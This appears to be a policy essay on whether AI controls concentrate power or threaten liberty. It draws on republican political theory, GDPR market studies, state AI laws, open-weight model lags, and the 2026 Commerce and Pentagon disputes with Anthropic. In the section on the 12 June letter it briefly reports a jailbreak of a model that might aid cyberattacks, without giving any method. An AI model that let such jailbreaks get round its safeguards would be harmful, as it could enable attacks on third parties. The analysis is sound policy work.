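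*A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos 2021), an imagined lunch between Pettit and a student that Pettit approved, uses a less brutal example. Nora, in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, has a husband who dotes on her and denies her almost nothing. He bans macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Nineteenth-century law nonetheless gives him enormous power over her, so she can do as she likes only while he remains fond of her. In a reply printed with the dialogue, Pettit compares freedom to immunity. Someone can escape a disease by luck, but an immune person would escape it under many kinds of exposure. Likewise, a free person would escape interference even if powerful people turned against her.

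Critics since William Paley in 1785 have answered that freedom from domination is just security against interference. In their view, a slave whose master is certain to remain kind has little to fear. Pettit replies that the two ideals recommend different things. Someone who cares only about interference could try to improve the master's character, while a republican wants to reduce the master's power over the slave.

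In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Nobody can be certain that a company will stay benevolent after a change of owner, or a government after an election, so people who care only about interference also have reason to worry about unchecked power. They will worry less if they think abuse is unlikely, whereas a republican counts the power itself as a loss. But a republican may value other things besides non-domination. Most people would hate to live in a community that regulated every detail of life, even if the rules were fair and public and so involved very little domination.

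American opponents of monopoly reached a similar position for different reasons. Louis Brandeis, who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, attacked both big banks and big government. He worried about monopoly's effect on democracy as well as on prices. Rosen (2016), in *The curse of bigness*, explains that Brandeis thought citizens could learn to govern themselves only in small communities. He considered an inert people the greatest threat to liberty. This is a reason to fear even a well-run monopoly, since people who leave every important decision to a competent manager may lose the ability to make decisions themselves. Brandeis also championed privacy and free speech, so people making either civil-liberties argument can cite him.

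The antimonopoly tradition is older than Brandeis and broader than a dislike of large companies. For much of American history, its main target was institutional rules that favoured some businesses over others, according to John's *Reframing the Monopoly Question*. Thomas Jefferson wanted a constitutional amendment to limit Congress's power to create monopolies. A licence that only a few AI companies could obtain would be a familiar grievance in this tradition, even if the companies were small or behaved well.

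### A provider who never refuses and never spies

Suppose a government licenses one company to run advanced AI and forbids everyone else to offer it or run it at home. The company answers every request and never reads what people ask. But its contract lets it refuse any request, inspect any conversation and close any account without giving a reason, and no court will hear a complaint. People use the model to study, do their jobs and write political speeches.

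Someone who defines liberty as non-interference has no objection to how the company treats its users, because it doesn't interfere with them. She can still object to the licensing law, which interferes with would-be rivals and with anyone who wants to run a model at home.

If liberty is non-domination, every customer is less free, because they study, work and speak only with the company's permission. They may also change their behavior. A journalist investigating the company, for example, might hesitate to ask its model for help, even if the company has never punished anyone. Hamilton makes the same point about a slave who adjusts his conduct to what his master would want, and so is controlled without any interference.

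This verdict is most convincing where the choices matter. If a company could cut people off only from a model that wrote birthday verses, hardly anyone would call its customers unfree, even though its power would be equally arbitrary. Where people need the model to earn a living or take part in politics, the republican description seems right. The description also fits key escrow, which would have left callers dependent on officials' restraint even if nobody ever retrieved a key.

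Now suppose three licensed companies compete. A customer turned away by one can go to another, so a company that refuses people without good reason loses business. The German jurist Franz Böhm, quoted by Mantzavinos, called competition "the most magnificent and most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history." Pincione (2010) similarly argues in *The Constitution of Nondomination* that dispersed economic power precludes domination and that free entry into markets helps disperse it.

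A market limited to three licensed companies does not have free entry, however, and the choice among them protects customers only if they can easily leave. In his reply to Mantzavinos, Pettit gives the example of a worker who puts up with objectionable treatment during high unemployment because she cannot afford to quit. The employer dominates her without making any threat. A business that has built its software around one model, or a person whose assistant has stored years of information about her life, could be in a similar position.

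Competitors can also form cartels. A German court ruled in 1897 that freedom of contract included the freedom to do so, and Germany had 385 cartels by 1905 and about 3,000 by 1925. Three AI companies might not need to conspire, since each could independently refuse the same requests to avoid the same bad publicity. Philosophers disagree about whether such independent refusals would be domination. *Republican Freedom* (2022) disputes Pettit's view that markets pose no direct threat to freedom because they impose nobody's will. The chapter argues that how a constraint arose matters less than whether it makes people less fit to be held responsible for what they do.

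Competition also protects customers less against spying than against refusals. A customer who is refused can switch to another company, but she can't tell when a company reads her conversations, and any of the three could. Only running the model on her own hardware would remove that ability entirely.

Suppose, finally, that there is again only one company, but the law constrains it. It must serve everyone on published terms, refuse requests only for listed reasons, explain each refusal and accept the decision of an independent tribunal. It may not read conversations without a warrant. Theodore Roosevelt favoured this sort of remedy for the trusts of his day, but Louis Brandeis distrusted it and wanted to break up the trusts.

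The customers are much freer than they were under the first company, although they still have only one to choose from. How much freer depends on what makes power arbitrary, and republican theorists disagree about that. On a procedural account, power stops being arbitrary once effective, commonly known rules reliably control it, so the law could remove most of the domination. On a democratic account, the people under the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. A statute that officials could rewrite at will would then only replace the company's domination with the officials'. Zimmermann had the same worry about relying on law to protect email.

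Legal duties also work only if somebody can detect a breach. A tribunal that can review the closure of an account would struggle to review a slight slant across millions of answers. Stanley values open models partly because outside researchers can examine them for bias and censorship and sometimes correct it. The search company Perplexity, for example, retrained DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to remove the censorship its makers had built in, though Stanley notes that nobody knows how thoroughly such retraining works.

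The third premise is therefore sound where people depend on AI that they can neither leave nor check, and much weaker where they can do either. The number of companies is only a rough guide to which is the case. Opponents of AI controls can make only limited use of the premise, because republican theorists do not count a law as a loss of freedom if citizens share control of it and can contest it, and they think a law that curbs arbitrary private power makes people freer. Duties on large developers could curb such power, and Hamilton uses the theory to argue for more accountability in AI. The premise is a stronger objection to limits on releasing model weights, because those limits take away customers' best means of leaving.

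### How the form of the argument differs

The privacy argument was about identifiable people, a direct infringement, and a wrong that the government could fully undo. The newer argument about concentration of power has none of these features to the same degree.

The concentration-of-power argument defends a collective good. One person can encrypt her own email, but she cannot disperse power over AI by herself, and if others disperse it, she benefits even if she never uses a computer. Hamilton distinguishes the domination of individual users from the power that companies gain over elections and other political processes, which harms everyone at once. It is therefore hard to find an individual comparable to the witness in a Guatemalan database. The contrast with privacy is not complete, since Rogaway argued that privacy was also a social good, and each customer of the sole provider has a complaint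 of her own.

The harm from licensing is also a prediction. Escrow would have done its harm at once, whereas licensing endangers liberty only if it keeps competitors out, the licensed companies stay well ahead, people come to depend on them and nothing else holds them to account. All four conditions must hold, so if each had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of harm would be only about 41 percent. Those figures are illustrative, but Stanley's change of mind shows how quickly a reasonable forecast can shift, since what looked like a tank in 2022 had begun to look more like a musket within three years. The uncertainty is about whether people will come to depend on unchecked power, not whether that power will be abused, because on Pettit's view the dependence itself makes them less free.

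Domination comes in degrees. People are less dominated when they can choose among thirty providers rather than three, or appeal to a tribunal rather than write to a complaints address. Key escrow was closer to all or nothing, because the government either held the key or did not, although the limits on key length in the export rules were a matter of degree. Someone who objects to concentrated power has to say how much is too much, and will find it hard to treat every increase as a violation of a right. A small increase might be justified if it prevents a serious harm.

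Finally, lifting AI controls may not prevent concentration of power. Abandoning escrow was enough to prevent its harm, but frontier models would still be very expensive to train if the government gave up AI licensing. Howard himself points out that Google's data, chips and data centres promote centralisation independently of safety rules. Opponents of concentrated power may therefore have to ask the government to do more, whereas Zimmermann mainly needed it to leave his program alone. Stanley wants policymakers to support open-source research. Brandeis argued in 1912 that competition without regulation destroys itself and ends in monopoly, and the laws he inspired created new federal bodies to prevent that.

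## Whether AI controls concentrate capability in a few firms

The second premise of the concentration-of-power argument is that AI controls confine advanced AI to a few firms and governments. Controls could concentrate AI in a few firms in two ways. Compliance may take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's, and limits on releasing weights may remove the free models that compete with paid services. Legislators can largely prevent the cost problem by exempting small firms, as American states have done, but they have no similar way to spare customers the loss of free models.

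### How a fixed cost falls on large and small developers

Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. A developer with forty employees, like one with forty thousand, needs lawyers to read the statute, staff to write a safety plan and perhaps outside experts to test its models. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how European rules spread abroad, notes that companies are more willing to pay such fixed costs when they earn more in the regulated market.

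Suppose, for illustration, that a law costs every developer $5 million a year, and that each would otherwise keep 15 percent of its revenue as profit. The profit of a developer with $50 million in revenue falls from $7.5 million to $2.5 million, while that of a developer with $5 billion in revenue falls from $750 million to $745 million. The small firm has lost two-thirds of the money it could have put into its next model. Some small firms will close or sell to a larger rival, and others will never start.

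If the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays 0.1 percent, which slightly favours the small firm. Developers above the threshold pay at most 1 percent of their revenue. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million would still lose money by crossing it, because it takes in an extra $2 million and owes $5 million. But a company growing as fast as a successful AI developer is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid a cost of 1 percent.

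In practice, compliance costs also rise with firm size. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* reports survey estimates for the EU's data-protection law ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms to $70 million for large ones. If the two developers in the example paid those amounts, the small one would spend 3.4 percent of its revenue and the large one 1.4 percent. The small firm's share would still be larger, but by a factor of about two and a half rather than a hundred.

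### Market concentration after the GDPR

That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. The European Union began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Economists have studied its effect on competition closely, partly because they can see which vendors a website uses. When someone opens a page, the browser also contacts the vendors that supply its advertising, videos and visitor statistics.

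*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites were using about 15 percent fewer vendors and had mostly kept the big ones. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google.

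The three economists measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. The index for all vendors rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171, and Google and Facebook accounted for all of the increase. By the end of the year the index had returned to 146. Among the four largest types of vendor, only advertising was still more concentrated than before, by 6 percent.

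The rebound is difficult to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and the study had no clean control group to show what they would have done without it. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have dropped vendors in alarm and then started adding them again as they grew less worried.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Google lost business, but less than its competitors did, so it ended up with a larger share of a smaller market. The less popular websites cut back most.

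The reported effects on smaller firms are larger but less certain. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, objects in *GDPR* (2025) that the results reflect Google's own actions in its store, which are hard to separate from the law's effects. The objection is fair, although CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in playing down its harms.

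Estimates of lost profit have changed considerably. A draft of *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that companies operating in the EU lost 8 percent of their profits on average, and that small technology companies lost almost twice as much. The later version by Frey and Presidente, which CNIL cites, put the loss for EU technology firms at 2.1 percent and found no fall in sales. The figures cover somewhat different groups of firms, but neither looks reliable enough to base policy on.

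Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law had increased concentration and burdened smaller firms disproportionately, in return for a modest gain in privacy. Even CNIL accepts that large companies find it easier to comply. A rule meant to restrain large technology companies may therefore strengthen them, at least for a while.

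The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI. The GDPR applied to small firms as well as large ones, and websites had a reason to prefer well-known vendors because they could be liable for what a vendor did with their visitors' data. American AI laws have so far put their main duties on the developers of the largest models, and a business that chooses a lesser-known model takes on no new liability under them. If legislators made businesses liable for the models they use, the GDPR would be a much closer parallel, since cautious businesses would probably pick the provider with the most compliance staff.

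### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The dispute over how AI controls affect small companies intensified in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. Venture capitalists, startup founders and some academics argued that the bill would damage small companies and open research. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had recently founded an AI company, was one of the best-known critics.

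Few small companies could afford to build a model above the $100 million threshold, so much of the complaint about them no longer applied. The complaint about open weights was stronger, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines and might be liable for what strangers did with them. Legislators amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and to make anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result. A developer could still worry about liability for cheaper modifications, and the simplest way to avoid it was to keep the weights private.

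Most of the companies that the bill would supposedly have entrenched opposed it, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The companies' opposition is evidence against the theory that safety laws favor incumbents, though Meta was then the leading American publisher of model weights and so had its own reason to object. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that protected small developers, when smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

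California's next attempt, SB 53, in force since January 2026, dropped the shutdown duty and focused on disclosure. A developer must publish a safety framework if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this, too, as a duty for large frontier developers.

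The small firm in the example would have no obligations under the heavier provisions of the California and New York laws. Even some well-known open-weight models appear to fall below the computing threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, about a seventeenth of California's threshold. Newer models have probably used more. Still, there is little reason to think that these state laws will concentrate AI by burdening small developers. Their thresholds may be too high for safety, since a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model.

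### When customers lose the free alternative

An exemption for small developers does not help people who only want to use someone else's model. When a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, any company with suitable chips can offer it to the public. Since none of these hosts paid to train it, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Closed providers can then charge more only to the extent that their own models are better or easier to use, and their customers can leave if the terms become unreasonable.

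If the law then prevents developers from releasing new weights, the hosts have only old models to sell. Downloaded copies keep working but fall further behind every month. Eventually a startup that needs a current model but cannot afford to train one has to accept the terms of one of the few companies that can.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses an economic model to give rough estimates of how better open models affect the AI market. In its data, the gap between the best models and the best open ones fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. It estimates that this raised the market share of alternatives to paid closed models from 19 to 39 percent, and that developers who build on AI gained benefits worth 18 or 49 percent of annual paid revenue, depending on the assumptions. A ban on new open models would presumably widen the gap over time and reduce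 both that market share and the benefits to developers.

The same calculation gives closed developers grounds for complaint. When open models improve, closed models lose value faster, and the companies that build them keep less of the benefit they create. This could weaken their incentive to build better models, which is a real drawback, though there is little sign of it in their present spending.

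The United States has not banned open-weight AI models, so nobody has observed the effects of a ban there. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The argument that limits on weights would concentrate AI in a few firms therefore rests on economic reasoning. The reasoning is sound, but its importance depends on how good the open models are and how many people use them.

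### How far behind open models are, and who uses them

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

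Other measures give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The gap is much smaller than in 2024, when an Epoch report cited in *Beyond the Binary* put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But there is no clear sign that it is still shrinking.

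These figures may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka points out that closed laboratories may also reach a given level of capability privately long before they release a model. Outsiders can therefore measure an open model's lag only against released models, not against those the laboratories' staff already use.

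Raschka's figures also suggest that if the US government banned Chinese models, Americans would fall back from a model three months behind the frontier to one about six months behind. A ban in July, when officials were discussing restrictions, would have set them back further, because Amazon did not release Ergo's weights until 1 December.

Data on providers' market shares are weaker. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted the AI suppliers that companies named in their 2025 annual reports. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. All other providers together accounted for 154. These counts show which suppliers established companies mention, not how much they spend, and fewer than a fifth of the reports named any supplier.

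Software developers who can easily switch between models often choose open ones. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they select, had open weights. Seven of those eight came from China. A survey of more than 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its figure is several months older and its traffic may have grown since.

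None of these counts covers the public's use of chatbots, where people tend to stay with a familiar product. But they show that open models are a working alternative for many businesses. A law that stopped the release of open models would take away something people use and benefit the few companies with the best closed models.

### Chips, data and capital

The main objection to this argument is that AI was concentrated before there were any significant AI controls. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that openness alone does not spread power, because someone who downloads a model does not gain the chips, data, labour or money needed to build one. A few companies also control the standard software tools. Google and Meta created the two main frameworks for building models, and Nvidia's software ties developers to its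 chips. Meredith Whittaker is president of the encrypted-messaging service Signal, so this objection does not come from people who trust governments with private information.

They argue that a large company may even gain power by giving a model away. Outsiders find the model's faults and improve it without pay. They also build products that fit the company's tools, and some rent its servers. The company can also present itself as a supporter of openness when legislators propose rules for it.

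Later evidence supports much of this. Amazon, which makes the best American open model, is also one of the largest sellers of computing power. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data in the detail that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers in its survey got open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and they named the cost of computing most often as the obstacle. The best model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on a general index. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so its admission of these weaknesses carries some weight.

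The objection is right about the power to build frontier models, which neither published weights nor deregulation would give everyone. It is much less convincing about power over customers. A hospital that cannot afford its own server can still move the same open-weight model from one host to another, so no single host can dictate terms and the original developer cannot cut the hospital off. That gives customers worried about refusal or sudden rule changes most of what they want, although a host can still read their queries. If chips and capital already concentrate AI, that is a reason to value the few things that counteract concentration. Widder, Whittaker and West have shown that open weights are not enough to prevent it, but they have not shown that losing open weights would do no harm.

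### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against restrictions on open models. It makes the corporate version of the concentration argument, which is that open weights strengthen competition and competition keeps the gains of AI from ending up "in a few hands." Relying on a few closed models, it argues, would leave critical technology with a few providers and create single points of failure. The letter acknowledges that open weights also carry risks but argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

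Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. They included nonprofits such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, but also Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which concentrated power hardly harms. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. Cloud companies can rent out servers for any model, and companies that build products on AI want it to be cheap.

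Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning officials about powerful open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thought such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which established firms benefit from rules that keep competitors out. Yet OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days of its publication, which suggests that a company's business model does not always predict what it will sign. They may have changed their minds, or they may have disliked the attention their absence had attracted.

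Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post Anthropic published a few days later. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology.

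Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models (copying them by training on their outputs), and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. In the full headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good."

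The charge that AI controls concentrate capability in a few firms is exaggerated but has some merit. Chinese laboratories are the main source of good open models. Anthropic says that distillation can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, and that they cannot build more powerful models than American companies without American chips. If the measures Anthropic supports worked, the best open models would fall further behind, for American customers as well as Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to stop authoritarian governments from gaining a military advantage, and he may be right that this matters more. The measures would still strengthen closed providers, including his own company.

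Compulsory testing could have a similar effect. Amodei's post leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but filters are little help to a developer that wants to publish its weights. Applying the same test to both kinds of model might therefore stop many more open releases than closed ones. If open models are more dangerous, this would be the right result, but it would still reduce competition.

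Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and that it was preparing to go public. But it has also supported rules that would cost it money. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with lawsuits and penalties for companies that broke the rules. According to Axios, OpenAI backed a milder version without these provisions. A cynic could say that Anthropic can afford the tests more easily than a newcomer can, and the illustrative arithmetic about fixed costs would support this if the law had no threshold. Motives are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which are true.

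### Public computing and antitrust

Revenue thresholds address compliance costs but don't ease the shortage of chips and capital. The Microsoft letter asks the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools. California's SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the cluster itself depends on later funding. In Switzerland, a public consortium has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, as Mozilla recounts.

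A public computing cluster could let universities examine models for bias and hidden faults without asking a company's permission. It could also keep an open model available if commercial developers stopped publishing theirs. It is much less likely to produce a rival to the best closed models, because a legislature would have to match the largest companies' spending year after year. Officials would also have to decide which researchers could use it, which would give them a new kind of influence over the field.

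Antitrust law addresses concentration more directly. Competition authorities can block mergers, and courts can forbid a company to use its strength in one market to win another. The letter discusses competition at length but does not call for more antitrust enforcement. The federal government's case against Google's search monopoly shows that antitrust remedies can reach AI products but can take years. The government sued in October 2020, and in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser. In that time, a model four months behind the frontier could have caught up and fallen behind again more than a dozen times. American antitrust law also generally leaves a company alone if it is ahead only because it built a better product or spent more on chips.

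## Whether AI controls give governments arbitrary power

AI controls can also let officials decide which companies can offer a model and who can use it. Every law gives somebody such authority, but the civil-liberties complaint is that officials can use AI controls arbitrarily, restricting whomever they like without having to justify it. The best evidence for this is the private letter from the US Commerce Department that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026.

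### Four marks of non-arbitrary power

Four things make it harder for officials to use a power as they please:

- Known standards let a company work out in advance what will bring a ban or a penalty.
- Stated reasons let other people check whether the facts support the decision.
- Equal application stops officials from going easy on friends and hard on critics.
- Independent review lets someone outside the chain of command overturn the decision.

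These marks concern how officials decide, and meeting them doesn't guarantee a good decision. An official who ignored all four might still ban a model that really was dangerous. Meeting them can also be risky in an emergency, because publishing exactly how a safeguard fails could help attackers, and the model stays online until the hearing ends. But officials who need secrecy and speed at the start can still explain their decision later.

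### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos for the general public. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive warned the administration. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they say it refused.

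On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, even a foreigner living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Within hours, the company had cut off access for everyone. The government had not ordered it to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

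The department did not publish the letter. It was an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular export needs a licence. Such notices take effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers, but this one applied to every foreigner in the world.

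One letter was enough only because the models were closed, so the government's power over users depended on Anthropic's.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An administration official in Axios' *Scoop* said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

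Both accounts could be largely true, because a jailbreak that works on several models matters most on the model that can do the most damage once its safeguards fail. To settle the dispute, someone would have had to compare what each model could do after a jailbreak. Rozenshtein, a law professor, still found the facts unclear three days after the letter.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that there were now enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he listed these partners in an annex. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not apply to Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers had been using. For a few days, access to one of the world's most capable models depended on a government-approved list,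 which makes this an unusually clear case of a control confining advanced AI to a few organisations.

The department withdrew the restrictions in full about 18 days after the first letter, although S&P Global (2026) still described the reversal as partial in mid-July. By then Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, had sued to have the order thrown out, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The withdrawal probably makes a ruling less likely, since courts are reluctant to decide disputes that have ended.

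### How the letter measures up

Anthropic could not have learned from any published standard that it needed a licence. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an export might reach a military-intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia. Neither specifies how capable a model must be, or how weak its safeguards must be, before the government acts.

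In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that guidance was still on its website. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Someone at Anthropic could have read every published rule and concluded that serving a customer in Toronto was legal.

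The department did slightly better at giving reasons. It gave Anthropic the legal grounds in its letter, and Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis to the fear of foreign intelligence services. The public had to rely on what officials told reporters. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. There may well have been a sound assessment, but nobody outside the government could check it while the order was in force.

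The record on equal treatment looks worse. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he had already expelled from the Pentagon. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the administration had repeatedly singled out one company for heavy-handed treatment while offering its rivals a light, voluntary scheme. They wrongly call the measure an executive order, but this does not affect their objection to controls imposed "without clear and fair standards."

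A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause its release, whereas OpenAI agreed two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials can reasonably treat a company that ignores a warning differently from one that heeds it. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July weakens EFF's view that the cyber risk was mostly hype, but it supports EFF's point that Anthropic's models were not uniquely dangerous.

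The letter was subject to little independent review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but Kessler said they did not have to approve such letters, and they did not review this one. The export-control statute also exempts most decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger can argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but can't win merely by showing that they reasoned badly.

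Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions before any court lifted them. The negotiation limited the department's power somewhat, and members of Congress from both parties later questioned how the department was using its powers. But Anthropic could negotiate because a long ban on its models would have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. A small developer would have had less leverage.

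### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

When the letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

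On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government typically reserves for companies from hostile countries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work.

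Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and it won in California. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth's designation violated the statute and was arbitrary.

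The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government's lawyers had backed away from the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the military was using, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining claim was that the government could no longer trust the company. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

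Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude's design to stop it performing certain military functions. This ruling could differ from the one in Anthropic's favour because the two cases rest on different statutes. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work.

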